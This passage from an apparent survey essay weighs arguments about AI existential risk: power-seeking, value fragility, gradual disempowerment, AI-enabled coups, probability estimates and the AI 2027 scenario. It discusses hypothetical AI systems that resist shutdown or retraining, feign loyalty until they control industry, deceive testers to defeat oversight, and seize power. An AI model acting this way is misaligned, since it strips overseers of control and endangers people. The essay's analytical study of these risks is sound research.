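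Gallow's even odds between any two plans still allow some first steps to be much more likely than others. If 900 of 1,000 equally attractive plans begin with making money, Sia will probably start there. Replying online to a similar objection, Gallow agreed that plans which open up more choices outnumber the others, but said they also leave more to chance, and he did not know which bias would be stronger. He also challenged anyone who disliked his way of choosing desires at random to propose a better one. That demand is fair, and it applies to both sides, since no developer picks an AI's goals at random.

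*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the bias towards keeping one's desires. It argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so never fails to pursue a goal it has. But an AI that still wanted paperclips could foresee that dropping the goal would lead to fewer of them, which might be enough to make it resist the change.

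Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea. In his framework, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of possible futures, and he proves that random agents tend to prefer power under several versions of this definition. But some kinds of power can't be ranked without knowing what the agent wants. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two offers. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's chance to 25 per cent, leaving the other nine at about 8 per cent each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest should take the first offer, while an agent that loves one outcome and is indifferent to the rest should take the second. Knowing only that agents seek power therefore isn't enough to predict which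 offer an agent will take.

The prediction becomes much stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful to almost any agent. Tarsney thinks most agents would be tempted to seize it unless they already expected a very good outcome or would have to sacrifice a lot in the attempt. They would be much less tempted if they had many strong rivals. The argument from goals therefore depends on whether an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is disputed. If Fearon is right that no one can overpower a nuclear state, even a ruthless AI may have little reason to try.

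### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The most confident pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the dangers of superintelligence for over two decades. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) likewise calls human extinction "the expected outcome". Bostrom also called catastrophe the default, but he hedged much more.

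They give three main reasons for expecting a superintelligence to have the wrong goals. First, developers grow an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, and they can't read its goals from those numbers. Second, training a system to produce a result doesn't necessarily make it want that result. For example, natural selection favoured human ancestors who found energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with almost no energy. Third, engineers usually learn from their failures, but the first failure with a superintelligence might kill everyone.

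MIRI also expects AI to pass quickly through the range of human ability, as it has in some games. In three days, the program AlphaGo Zero went from playing the board game Go at random to playing it better than any person. But MIRI does not think doom is inevitable, because governments could prevent anyone from building a superintelligence.

Natural selection shows that a training process can produce creatures with goals of their own. It is weaker evidence that AI training will do so, because developers can test a system and retrain it, whereas natural selection had no such check when humans came to enjoy sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that testing an AI too weak to take over can't show what it would do once it could. This is their strongest point, but how much it matters depends on whether good behaviour carries over from weak systems to strong ones, and nobody has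 been able to test that on an AI capable of taking over.

### Would small errors in values be fatal?

Extinction is nearly certain only if even slightly wrong goals are deadly, or if training produces goals far from the intended ones. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile. For example, an AI with every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with one perfect moment, repeated for ever.

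Grace replies that omitting a whole value would be a strange mistake for an AI that learns from a vast number of examples. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. But a face without a nose also looks badly wrong, and AI that learns from photographs doesn't forget noses. People also differ in their values, and most of us don't think a future chosen by other people would be as bad as extinction. The question is therefore how close an AI's values must be to ours, and whether training can get them that close. Grace makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to share our values, since its real ones could be anything.

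One weakness in Grace's comparison is that an image generator produces typical faces, while a superintelligence might search for the best possible future according to its values. Such a search can find outcomes that score extremely well because the values are slightly wrong, and those outcomes may look nothing like the training examples. The risk is greatest for true maximisers, which Grace thinks developers may never build. An AI that preferred ordinary, well-tested solutions would be much less likely to turn a small error in its values into a disaster.

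Thorstad cites evidence that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgments, so a superintelligence would probably know that most people object to human extinction. But it might not act on that knowledge, just as fraudsters know that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway. Tests of current models provide some evidence about whether AI acts on the values it has learned.

### From takeover to extinction

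If an AI with the wrong goals took control, it would not necessarily kill everyone. Tarsney notes that people might lose their power, which could itself be a catastrophe, suffer from whatever the AI wanted to achieve, or be killed or enslaved so that the AI could protect its position.

A superintelligence could have three reasons to kill people. One is to remove a threat. In a passage that Gallow quotes, Bostrom wrote that people "might constitute potential threats" and are certainly physical resources. A very powerful AI would have little to fear from rifles, but people might build a second superintelligence to compete with it. That possibility is a serious reason to take away their computers and chip factories, but a weaker reason to kill them, unless killing them is easier.

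The AI might also want the things people need to live, such as land, water and energy. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model in which an AI divides its resources among the regions of a universe. If the AI doesn't care what happens in a region, it takes the region's resources whenever it would gain more than it used to get them. They argue that anyone who expects an indifferent AI to leave people alone has to show that the AI would not come out ahead by taking people's resources. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, and compares it to the way he grinds coffee beans because he doesn't care about them. We can infer little from the result about an AI that does care about people.

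People might also die as a side effect of industry, if an AI with no wish to kill anyone kept building on Earth without caring about the waste heat. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If AI-run factories doubled their energy use every year from today's total, and the energy didn't come from sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, their waste heat would match the absorbed sunlight in about 13 years. That much heat would make the planet roughly 50°C hotter.

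The main reason to expect a superintelligence to spare people is that it would lose very little by doing so. The Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI with access to the whole solar system could leave the planet alone and still collect nearly all of that light. Yudkowsky answers that the AI would need a reason to make even a small sacrifice. Billionaires could give every stranger they meet a hundred dollars without noticing, but they don't. The AI might also have to give up more at first, when all its factories were still on Earth and sparing people meant expanding more slowly.

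But sparing people would take so few of the AI's resources that it might do so even if it cared about them only a little. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, has argued that an AI trained on human writing and behaviour could well end up with a little concern for people among its other values. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11 per cent, which implies about even odds of mass death after a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even if the AI did learn some concern for people, that concern would probably be distorted. An AI that liked having people around might keep only a few, or breed them to suit its preferences, as people have done with dogs.

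AI might also spare people because both sides gain from peace. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein compare the present situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace. People can switch off or retrain an AI, so an AI with different goals has a reason to strike first, and people who know this have a reason to do the same. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue. Both sides could then gain from trade year after year, and a war would end those gains. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* similarly notes that people with very different goals, some of them bad, already cooperate.

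This argument could work well within Bales's Goldilocks zone, but it is less convincing for a much more capable AI. Trade would not guarantee people enough to live on, just as wages would not under full automation. Laws would protect people's property only while somebody could enforce them.

Extinction seems a plausible result of a takeover, but far from an automatic one. It is most likely if the AI has no concern for people and still depends on the Earth, and much less likely if the AI cares even a little about keeping people alive. Even then, people would be disempowered, because they would survive only at the AI's discretion.

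### Concepts and evidence

Some of these disputes are conceptual. Philosophers can examine whether intelligence is compatible with any goal, or whether power is useful to most agents, without studying AI systems. The pessimists have a good case for the modest claims that dangerous goals are possible and that power would help to achieve many of them.

The steps from there to catastrophe are mostly empirical. They depend on whether developers build AI with long-term goals, which goals training produces, how closely those goals match human values, and how difficult and risky it would be for the AI to seize control. Whether the AI would kill people also depends on how much it cares about them and how much it needs the Earth. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that getting from self-preservation to catastrophic resistance takes substantial extra assumptions, and that the empirical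 case needs much more evidence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, concludes that none of the leading defences establishes instrumental convergence in the strong form the argument requires. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) accepts that such criticisms increase the need for evidence but says they "do not dissolve the safety concern". Bales and colleagues consider it unsettled whether AI will seek power. Researchers can study the goals of current systems, but none of those systems has had a realistic chance to take over the world.

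## Losing influence without a takeover: arguments from institutions and incentives

People could lose control of their future even if no AI ever tried to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well mainly because they needed people to function. Companies needed workers and customers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread through people. If AI could fill all these roles better and more cheaply, the same institutions might keep growing while doing less and less for people.

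People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, go on strike or stop buying from a company. They also have influence simply because institutions need them. Even leaders who care little about their people have to keep them fed, because a starving population can't sustain an army. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than voting or protest, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. They argue that even gradual progress in AI could remove it.

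### The economy

In the United States, workers' pay has made up about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. People mostly produce things for other people. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, sailors and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because she earns hers by doing something useful for others.

If AI replaced most workers, they would lose their wages and, with them, much of their influence over what companies make. Companies would also let AI make decisions, because a shipping firm that waited until morning for a manager to approve each new route would lose business to one that let its AI act at once. Employing people also brings payroll taxes and safety rules that don't apply to software. If students expect AI to do the accounts in ten years, fewer will train as accountants, which gives firms another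 reason to automate.

Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay rich, or get richer, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

### The state

Rulers who needed money and soldiers often had to give something in return, such as schools, legal rights or a vote. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped turn both countries into democracies after two generations.

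Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. An automated force would not have that reason to refuse, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it began. If taxes on AI companies funded the government, it would also lose a financial reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated.

Elections might continue even as people lost influence over government. Politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law means. The law could become too complicated for any citizen to challenge without AI help. Governments would have ordinary reasons to replace people with AI, since automated offices are cheap to run and a state that kept human officials and soldiers might fall behind its rivals.

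### Culture

Culture here includes beliefs, habits and values as well as art. Harmful ideas have always spread, but communities that adopted the worst of them tended to die out or lose to their neighbours, which limited the damage. A sect that forbids its members to have children, for instance, needs new converts to survive. If AI systems could keep an ideology going by themselves, it could survive however much it harmed people.

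A minor case occurred in early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave like Sydney. The harm was slight, but Sydney spread partly because AI could reproduce it easily.

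People could lose influence over culture while enjoying more of it than ever. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the states around them. Culture is the most speculative part of the argument because it shapes people's preferences, which makes it hard to tell when it has stopped satisfying them.

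### One loss leads to another

A healthy state might protect people when the economy no longer needs them. But businesses can also influence the state, as tobacco companies did when they spent decades using their profits to sway governments and public attitudes. And if the state supports everyone who has lost a job, those people come to depend on it at a time when it no longer needs them.

An imaginary country initially produces 100 units of output a year. Its government taxes wages at 40 per cent and income from capital, such as profits and rent, at 15 per cent. AI then quadruples output, but total wages fall to a third of their old level.

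| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 400 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 380 |
| Tax on wages | 24 | 8 |
| Tax on capital income | 6 | 57 |
| Workers' share of all tax | 80% | 12% |

The government still spends 30 on public services and pays the extra 35 to working households. Their income after tax rises from 36 to 47, and politicians who promise faster automation win elections. Most of these households are pleased with the change, but they have suffered relative disempowerment. They now receive 12 per cent of the country's income instead of 36 per cent, and three-quarters of what they receive comes from the government.

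Over the next decade, AI companies come to fund most election campaigns and produce most of the news. The army and police automate to keep up with a neighbouring country. Then data centres start to compete with households for land and electricity, and the cost of living triples. The government gets nearly all its revenue from the companies that own the data centres, and doesn't raise the payment. The 47 units now buy what about 16 bought before, so households are less than half as well off as they were before AI, in a country that produces four times as much. They go on strike, but nobody needs their work. They can still vote, but every party relies on the same donors and the same AI advice. The disempowerment is now absolute, although nobody planned it.

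The example uses invented numbers and shows only that these steps are compatible. A government could raise the payment at any stage, so the story's plausibility depends on whether anyone would still have both the power and a reason to make it do so.

### Earlier warnings about competition

Paul Christiano described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). AI is especially good at pursuing goals that people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, but these only roughly match what people want. A police force with powerful AI might find it easier to discourage reports than to prevent crimes. For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures, but eventually the system would become too complicated for them to correct. He also described a more violent ending, closer to a takeover, in which some AI systems seek influence, make themselves useful while that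 helps them, and turn on people during a war or another crisis.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) consists largely of stories in which humanity dies out and no single person or machine is to blame. Companies automate their managers first in one story and their engineers first in another. In both, the automated companies come to trade mainly with one another and eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going even if one member wanders off. Shutting down one company would achieve little, because competition would push another into its place. Kulveit and colleagues report that in 2024 he estimated a 50 per cent chance, on top of other risks, that people would gradually cede control to AI and then die out. Hendrycks expects competition to select for selfish AI, and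 he also thinks the process could end in extinction.

The last step of Critch's stories is the least convincing, because companies that answered to human shareholders would have good reason to leave them enough oxygen to survive. In the stories, the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training, so the stories already involve misaligned AI.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as an AI takeover. An accumulative risk builds up from lesser harms, including manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption, which weaken a society until it collapses irreversibly (Jedlička 2026, *Why do we need social singularity*). Gradual disempowerment also builds up slowly, but it need not end in collapse, because institutions might still work extremely well after they had stopped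 serving people.

### What oil states show

No country has yet run on AI labour, so Kulveit and colleagues look at "rentier states", whose income comes largely from oil or other sources rather than their citizens' work. Such governments can do without most people's taxes and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version the "intelligence curse". Amadori and colleagues explain that the name comes from the "resource curse", the hypothesis that countries rich in natural resources tend to have less democracy, development and civil liberty.

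The evidence for the resource curse is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil was associated with less democracy, even after allowing for differences in wealth and religion. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and kept more of the money. Oil has probably tended to hinder democracy in recent decades, but many countries have escaped this effect.

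Norway, the best-known exception, was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969. It puts the state's oil revenue into a fund and aims to spend only about 3 per cent of the fund each year. Botswana has likewise held regular elections since independence despite depending on diamonds. These cases suggest that good institutions can survive a large influx of money if they are in place before it arrives. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the Norwegian state still depends on its citizens, most of whom work and pay high taxes.

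The Gulf states also complicate the theory. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work and have few political rights, while citizens receive generous benefits. Enslaved people also did essential work and had no vote. Being needed gives people influence only if they can safely withhold their labour. People whom the economy doesn't need may still live well if the rulers regard them as their own. But even the richest oil monarch relies on human soldiers, officials and engineers. A ruler with sufficiently capable AI would not need them, so people could lose more influence than they have in any oil state.

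### When a few no longer need the many

In the imaginary country, the owners of capital keep 323 units after tax. If there are only a few of them, they might act to reduce everyone else's influence rather than wait for it to fade.

Seizing power has usually required many people's help. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, but troops would not storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove the need for such help. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal only to that leader. A developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later bought. A small group could have exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons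 design.

Each of these plots needs AI that reliably obeys the plotters, so technical progress on alignment could make a coup easier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, testing it for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems.

Unlike a coup, gradual disempowerment need not be deliberate. But the two dangers are connected, because people would find it much harder to reverse a coup if nobody needed their work.

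### Ownership, advice and alignment

Davidson is sceptical that everyone could lose power gradually. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes on the paper, he argues that if people stop earning wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human unless AI systems gain property of their own. Even if AIs earned wages, developers could make so many copies that competition kept wages low, and governments could tax them. He accepts that this might leave very few people with power, but he can't see why presidents and the heads of AI companies would let themselves be disempowered too. He guesses that a future in which AI is aligned and all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

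Owning something does not always mean controlling it. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. These precedents are imperfect, because English kings did not lose their power quietly (one was beheaded and another driven from the throne), and both kings and aristocrats lost it to other people rather than to AI. Davidson is probably right that rule by a narrow elite is more likely than a world in which no human has power, but people outside the elite would lose their influence in either case.

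Davidson also expects aligned AI to warn its users. Truthful assistants would tell leaders if they were heading for disaster, and the leaders could probably agree on a remedy because only a few people would need to agree. Ordinary citizens might have AI representatives as well. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay by a co-author of the original paper, replies that companies and governments would have representatives too, and could afford better ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces human opponents and can sometimes outwit them, but she would probably lose if she had a cheap AI lawyer and the company had the best available. A company's AIs could also coordinate easily, while millions of personal AIs would serve people who disagree with one another. The essay concludes that personal AI would help somewhat, but that people would also need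 a state committed to empowering its citizens.

To test his view, Davidson wrote a story in which the warnings fail. About twenty leading developers compete for customers, who prefer AI that flatters them. People adopt beliefs that excuse giving AI more control and treat the few truthful systems as biased. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that diverts over 99 per cent of the proceeds to its own purposes. He found the story more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

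The story requires AI that is misaligned but doesn't seek power, and Davidson doubts that this would last, because people could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. If the systems were good enough to help, alignment would improve, and if they sabotaged the work, a takeover would be the greater worry.

Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Suppose every company's AI follows its owners' wishes, and each company buys farmland for data centres. Food becomes expensive even though no AI has disobeyed anyone. Fishing fleets create a similar problem when they overfish, and governments sometimes solve it with quotas. Aligned AI might make agreements on such limits easier to reach, but it would not give powerful people a reason to include everyone else in them.

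The drift could also begin while people are still doing much of the work. *Who's in Charge* (2026), which studies how people use language models, expects people to compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against independent AI. Those teams could win by being more efficient, even if their output reflected human values less well, and a growing share of important work would then depart from those values.

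### Is there time to change course?

Davidson argues that a slow danger leaves time to study it and respond, with help from better AI than we have now. Jedlička expects people to resist. He objects that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh describe feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that slows the process, such as political movements and open conflict. He also thinks that the expectation of powerful AI could disrupt society before the AI arrives, much as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank.

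Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and regulation, but they expect both to weaken as AI spreads. Historical evidence supports Jedlička, since industrial societies have repeatedly fought over new technology and changed its course. But many of those who fought could quit their jobs or refuse to join the army. Resistance would be most effective while employers and governments still needed people, but the harm would also be hardest to see then.

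How well institutions worked at the start would also matter. The forum post *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that Kulveit and colleagues assume today's institutions serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If institutions don't, people may have less time than Kulveit and colleagues imply.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that losing influence is permanent only if people also lose every realistic way of getting it back. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* (2025) considers how people could lose their influence for good even if they could shut AI systems down. A country whose hospitals, farms and power stations all ran on AI could hardly shut it down without losing medical care, food and electricity.

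People might also forget how to govern. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that governments will keep moving their experts from long-term problems to the latest visible crisis, until too few people can still challenge an AI's decisions. In the paper's simulation, this loss of expertise becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as a formal right to contest decisions. These figures are model outputs, not forecasts based on data, but the mechanism is plausible because skills fade when nobody uses them.

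Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the decline in human influence, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and limiting AI's ownership of assets. They consider such limits stopgaps, because the more a rule reduces wealth, the more people gain by evading it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind others.

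*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) describes one such tax in detail. Companies usually charge for language models by the token, a small chunk of text. A 10 per cent tax would add ten cents to each dollar of a consumer's bill, and the country where the customer used the AI would collect it, so countries without their own AI companies would also benefit. Irwin and colleagues want governments to act before they lose their incentive to look after their citizens. But the tax would itself make governments depend on AI for revenue, much as rentier states depend on oil. Davidson suggests giving everyone money to invest and letting them spend only the returns. People would then depend less on each year's budget, but would still need a government willing to protect their property.

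## Scenarios and step-by-step estimates of catastrophe

The arguments about goals, power and institutions each cover only part of the path to catastrophe. To judge the whole path, some researchers break it into steps. They then either write a story that includes every step (a scenario) or estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates.

Multiplying the probabilities of each step works only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a driver has a 10 per cent chance of skidding on an icy road and, if she skids, a 50 per cent chance of crashing. Her chance of crashing that way is 5 per cent. Using her chance of crashing on an ordinary day instead of the 50 per cent would give a much lower answer. Forecasters of AI catastrophe can easily make the same mistake, because it is hard to imagine a world in which the earlier steps have happened.

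### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity against its wishes by 2070. He chose a date that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see.

| Step, by 2070 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands how power works, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy | 65% | 65% |
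| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building a version that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

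He doubted the incentives mainly because collections of specialised systems might be able to do the work, much as Drexler proposed. On alignment, he expected it to be very hard to build AI that would never seek power in any situation. But developers need only AI that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and he was much less sure how hard that would be. Ordinary testing would expose many faults, unless a system was hiding them.

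A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to give some warning before damage on that scale, but he doubted that every developer would heed it. He also saw a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage and the end of human control. Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, by one estimate he cites, without ending human control.

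In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the individual steps. Faster AI progress could account for a rise to about 10 per cent, which is what the last four steps in the table multiply to if the first two are certain. Companies already sell AI agents, so the incentives are now hard to doubt, and the first step looks much more likely than it did in 2021. An estimate well above 10 per cent requires more pessimism than Carlsmith originally had about alignment or about people's ability to respond. Faster progress might justify some of that pessimism by leaving less time for both.

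### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four "survival stories", and a difficulty with each:

- Science hits a barrier, and nobody works out how to build extremely powerful AI. But AI has improved quickly with more computing power, and millions of merely human-level systems in charge of factories and weapons might be dangerous enough.
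- Humanity bans the research. But the ban would have to last for thousands of years, while every country and company had a reason to break it.
- Powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. But people and AI may compete for resources, and AI may resist people's attempts to control it.
- Some AI does have destructive goals, but people reliably detect it and disable it. But human overseers and off switches sometimes fail, and AI keeps getting more capable.

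Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The philosophers compare this to tossing up to four coins, where a single head is enough to survive. They work out the risk for several imaginary people, each of whom estimates the chance that a story succeeds if the ones before it have failed:

| | Scientific barrier | Ban | Safe goals | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
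| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's estimate of the risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for each story differ only ninefold. Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's figures and conclude that the risk is at least 5 per cent. To put the risk below 5 per cent, someone who gives a barrier or a ban an 80 per cent chance of working must also be more than 75 per cent confident that, if the barrier and the ban both failed, safe goals or oversight would work.

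This 5 per cent is not comparable with Carlsmith's. It covers a few thousand years instead of five decades. It also includes extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not AI rule that leaves people free in their private lives. The rich citizens whose votes no longer matter might therefore count as survivors under this definition, but Carlsmith would probably call their situation a catastrophe if AI had forced it on them.

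The case against oversight depends heavily on the long period it considers. If the risk of destruction were one in a thousand every year, humanity would have only a 14 per cent chance of lasting 2,000 years. But if the risk were 1 per cent in the first century and halved in each century after that, the total risk would never reach 2 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety won't improve so smoothly, because each new ability may bring a dangerous period before safeguards catch up. That is plausible while AI keeps gaining new abilities, but they don't show that this would continue for thousands of years.

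Cappelen and colleagues' analysis also implies that preventing a smaller disaster could make a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a safety system might stop an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nobody is hurt, nobody demands a ban, and in 2040 a more capable AI gets past the same safeguards and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues suggest preparing to use any accident or near miss to win support for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

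### An argument to 2100

Cappelen and colleagues build partly on an argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung, who concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If they can build it, they will.
3. If they build it, some of it will be misaligned.
4. Some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
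5. It will succeed.

Dung supports the first claim with the steady gains from training larger models, and the second with competition between developers. He expects misalignment because alignment is technically hard and many groups may build such systems. The fourth claim relies on instrumental convergence.

The fifth claim is true by definition, because Dung calls an AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed if it tried. This makes the first claim much stronger than it looks, since the AI would have to be able to defeat every army, every safeguard and any other AI that people used against it. Carlsmith starts with a much less capable AI and then gives it only a 40 per cent chance of getting from serious damage to disempowerment.

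Dung invites readers to supply their own probabilities. Someone who gives each of the first four claims an 80 per cent chance should put the risk from this route at 41 per cent, and someone who gives each 60 per cent should put it at 13 per cent. So people who find every step fairly plausible may see the danger as serious, but they would need to be almost certain of every step to accept that disempowerment *will* happen.

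### What can go wrong with the multiplication

The steps often share causes. The moderate optimist gives oversight a 50 per cent chance of working if AI has dangerous goals. But AI might have dangerous goals because it deceived the people who tested it, and the same deception could defeat oversight. If this raised the chance that oversight fails from 50 to 90 per cent, the overall risk would rise from 6.25 to 11.25 per cent.

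The number of steps also affects the estimate. People are reluctant to call anything more than 90 per cent likely, and ten steps at 90 per cent multiply to only 35 per cent. An author can therefore make almost any event look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. Carlsmith tried to guard against this by recasting his argument in three steps, with chances of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He admitted that this was a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in the original six steps.

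Leaving out a route to catastrophe or survival also changes the estimate. Carlsmith's estimate leaves out, for example, AI that might seek power without meeting his definition of an advanced system, and AI that developers might build out of curiosity without a strong incentive. He thought such cases would add a percentage point or two. He also deliberately left out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. A commenter on the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warned that a narrow definition can make readers feel safer than they should, because it moves some of the danger into another category. Leaving out a way to survive can make the estimate too high. If a fifth way, such as a lasting stalemate between rival misaligned AIs, had a 50 per cent chance of working when the others failed, the moderate optimist's estimate of catastrophe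 would fall by half.

Step-by-step estimates are much less precise than they look. When Carlsmith entered low and high figures for his steps, the results ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. Most of the people he discussed the subject with were also worried about it already. The calculation can still help two people who put the risk at 1 per cent and 40 per cent find out whether they disagree about alignment, governments or the AI itself.

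### *AI 2027*

The best-known recent scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. They wrote it one period at a time, asking what would plausibly happen next. They drew on existing trends, about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than a hundred people.

In the story, a fictional American company automates its AI research during 2027, with a Chinese rival a few months behind. Staff then find evidence that their best system is misaligned, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company carries on. Its AI pretends to be loyal until it controls enough industry to do without people, then kills nearly all of them in 2030. In the other, the company slows down, replaces the suspect system with one that researchers can understand better, and eventually builds an aligned superintelligence. People become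 very rich in this more hopeful ending, but a small committee controls the AI, so almost everyone depends on its members' goodwill.

The authors never regarded 2027 as certain. By the end of 2025, they had published a new model that put fully automated programming about three years later than their original one. They also checked their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been roughly two-thirds as fast as they expected.

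In the scenario, the leading company improves its algorithms twice as fast in late 2026 as it would without AI. That is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, although METR measured something slightly different and its result was uncertain. The early part of the scenario has therefore been fairly accurate about AI research. This is little evidence for either ending, because the endings depend on the goals of a much more capable AI and on how people would respond.

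Every added detail also makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written, even if it makes the story more convincing. Sarma and colleagues recommend using scenarios the way defence planners do, to prepare for plausible and serious events without first agreeing on their probability. They point out that few forecasts about advanced AI can be checked yet, so nobody knows whose methods are reliable. A government also can't tell from a forecast of 20 per cent alone whether a particular policy would lower the risk. They suggest choosing warning signs in advance. For example, planners should rethink any scenario that assumes slow progress if AI comes to do more than half of AI research. Anthropic's own figure for that share in August 2026 was about a quarter.

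### Could AI physically kill everyone?

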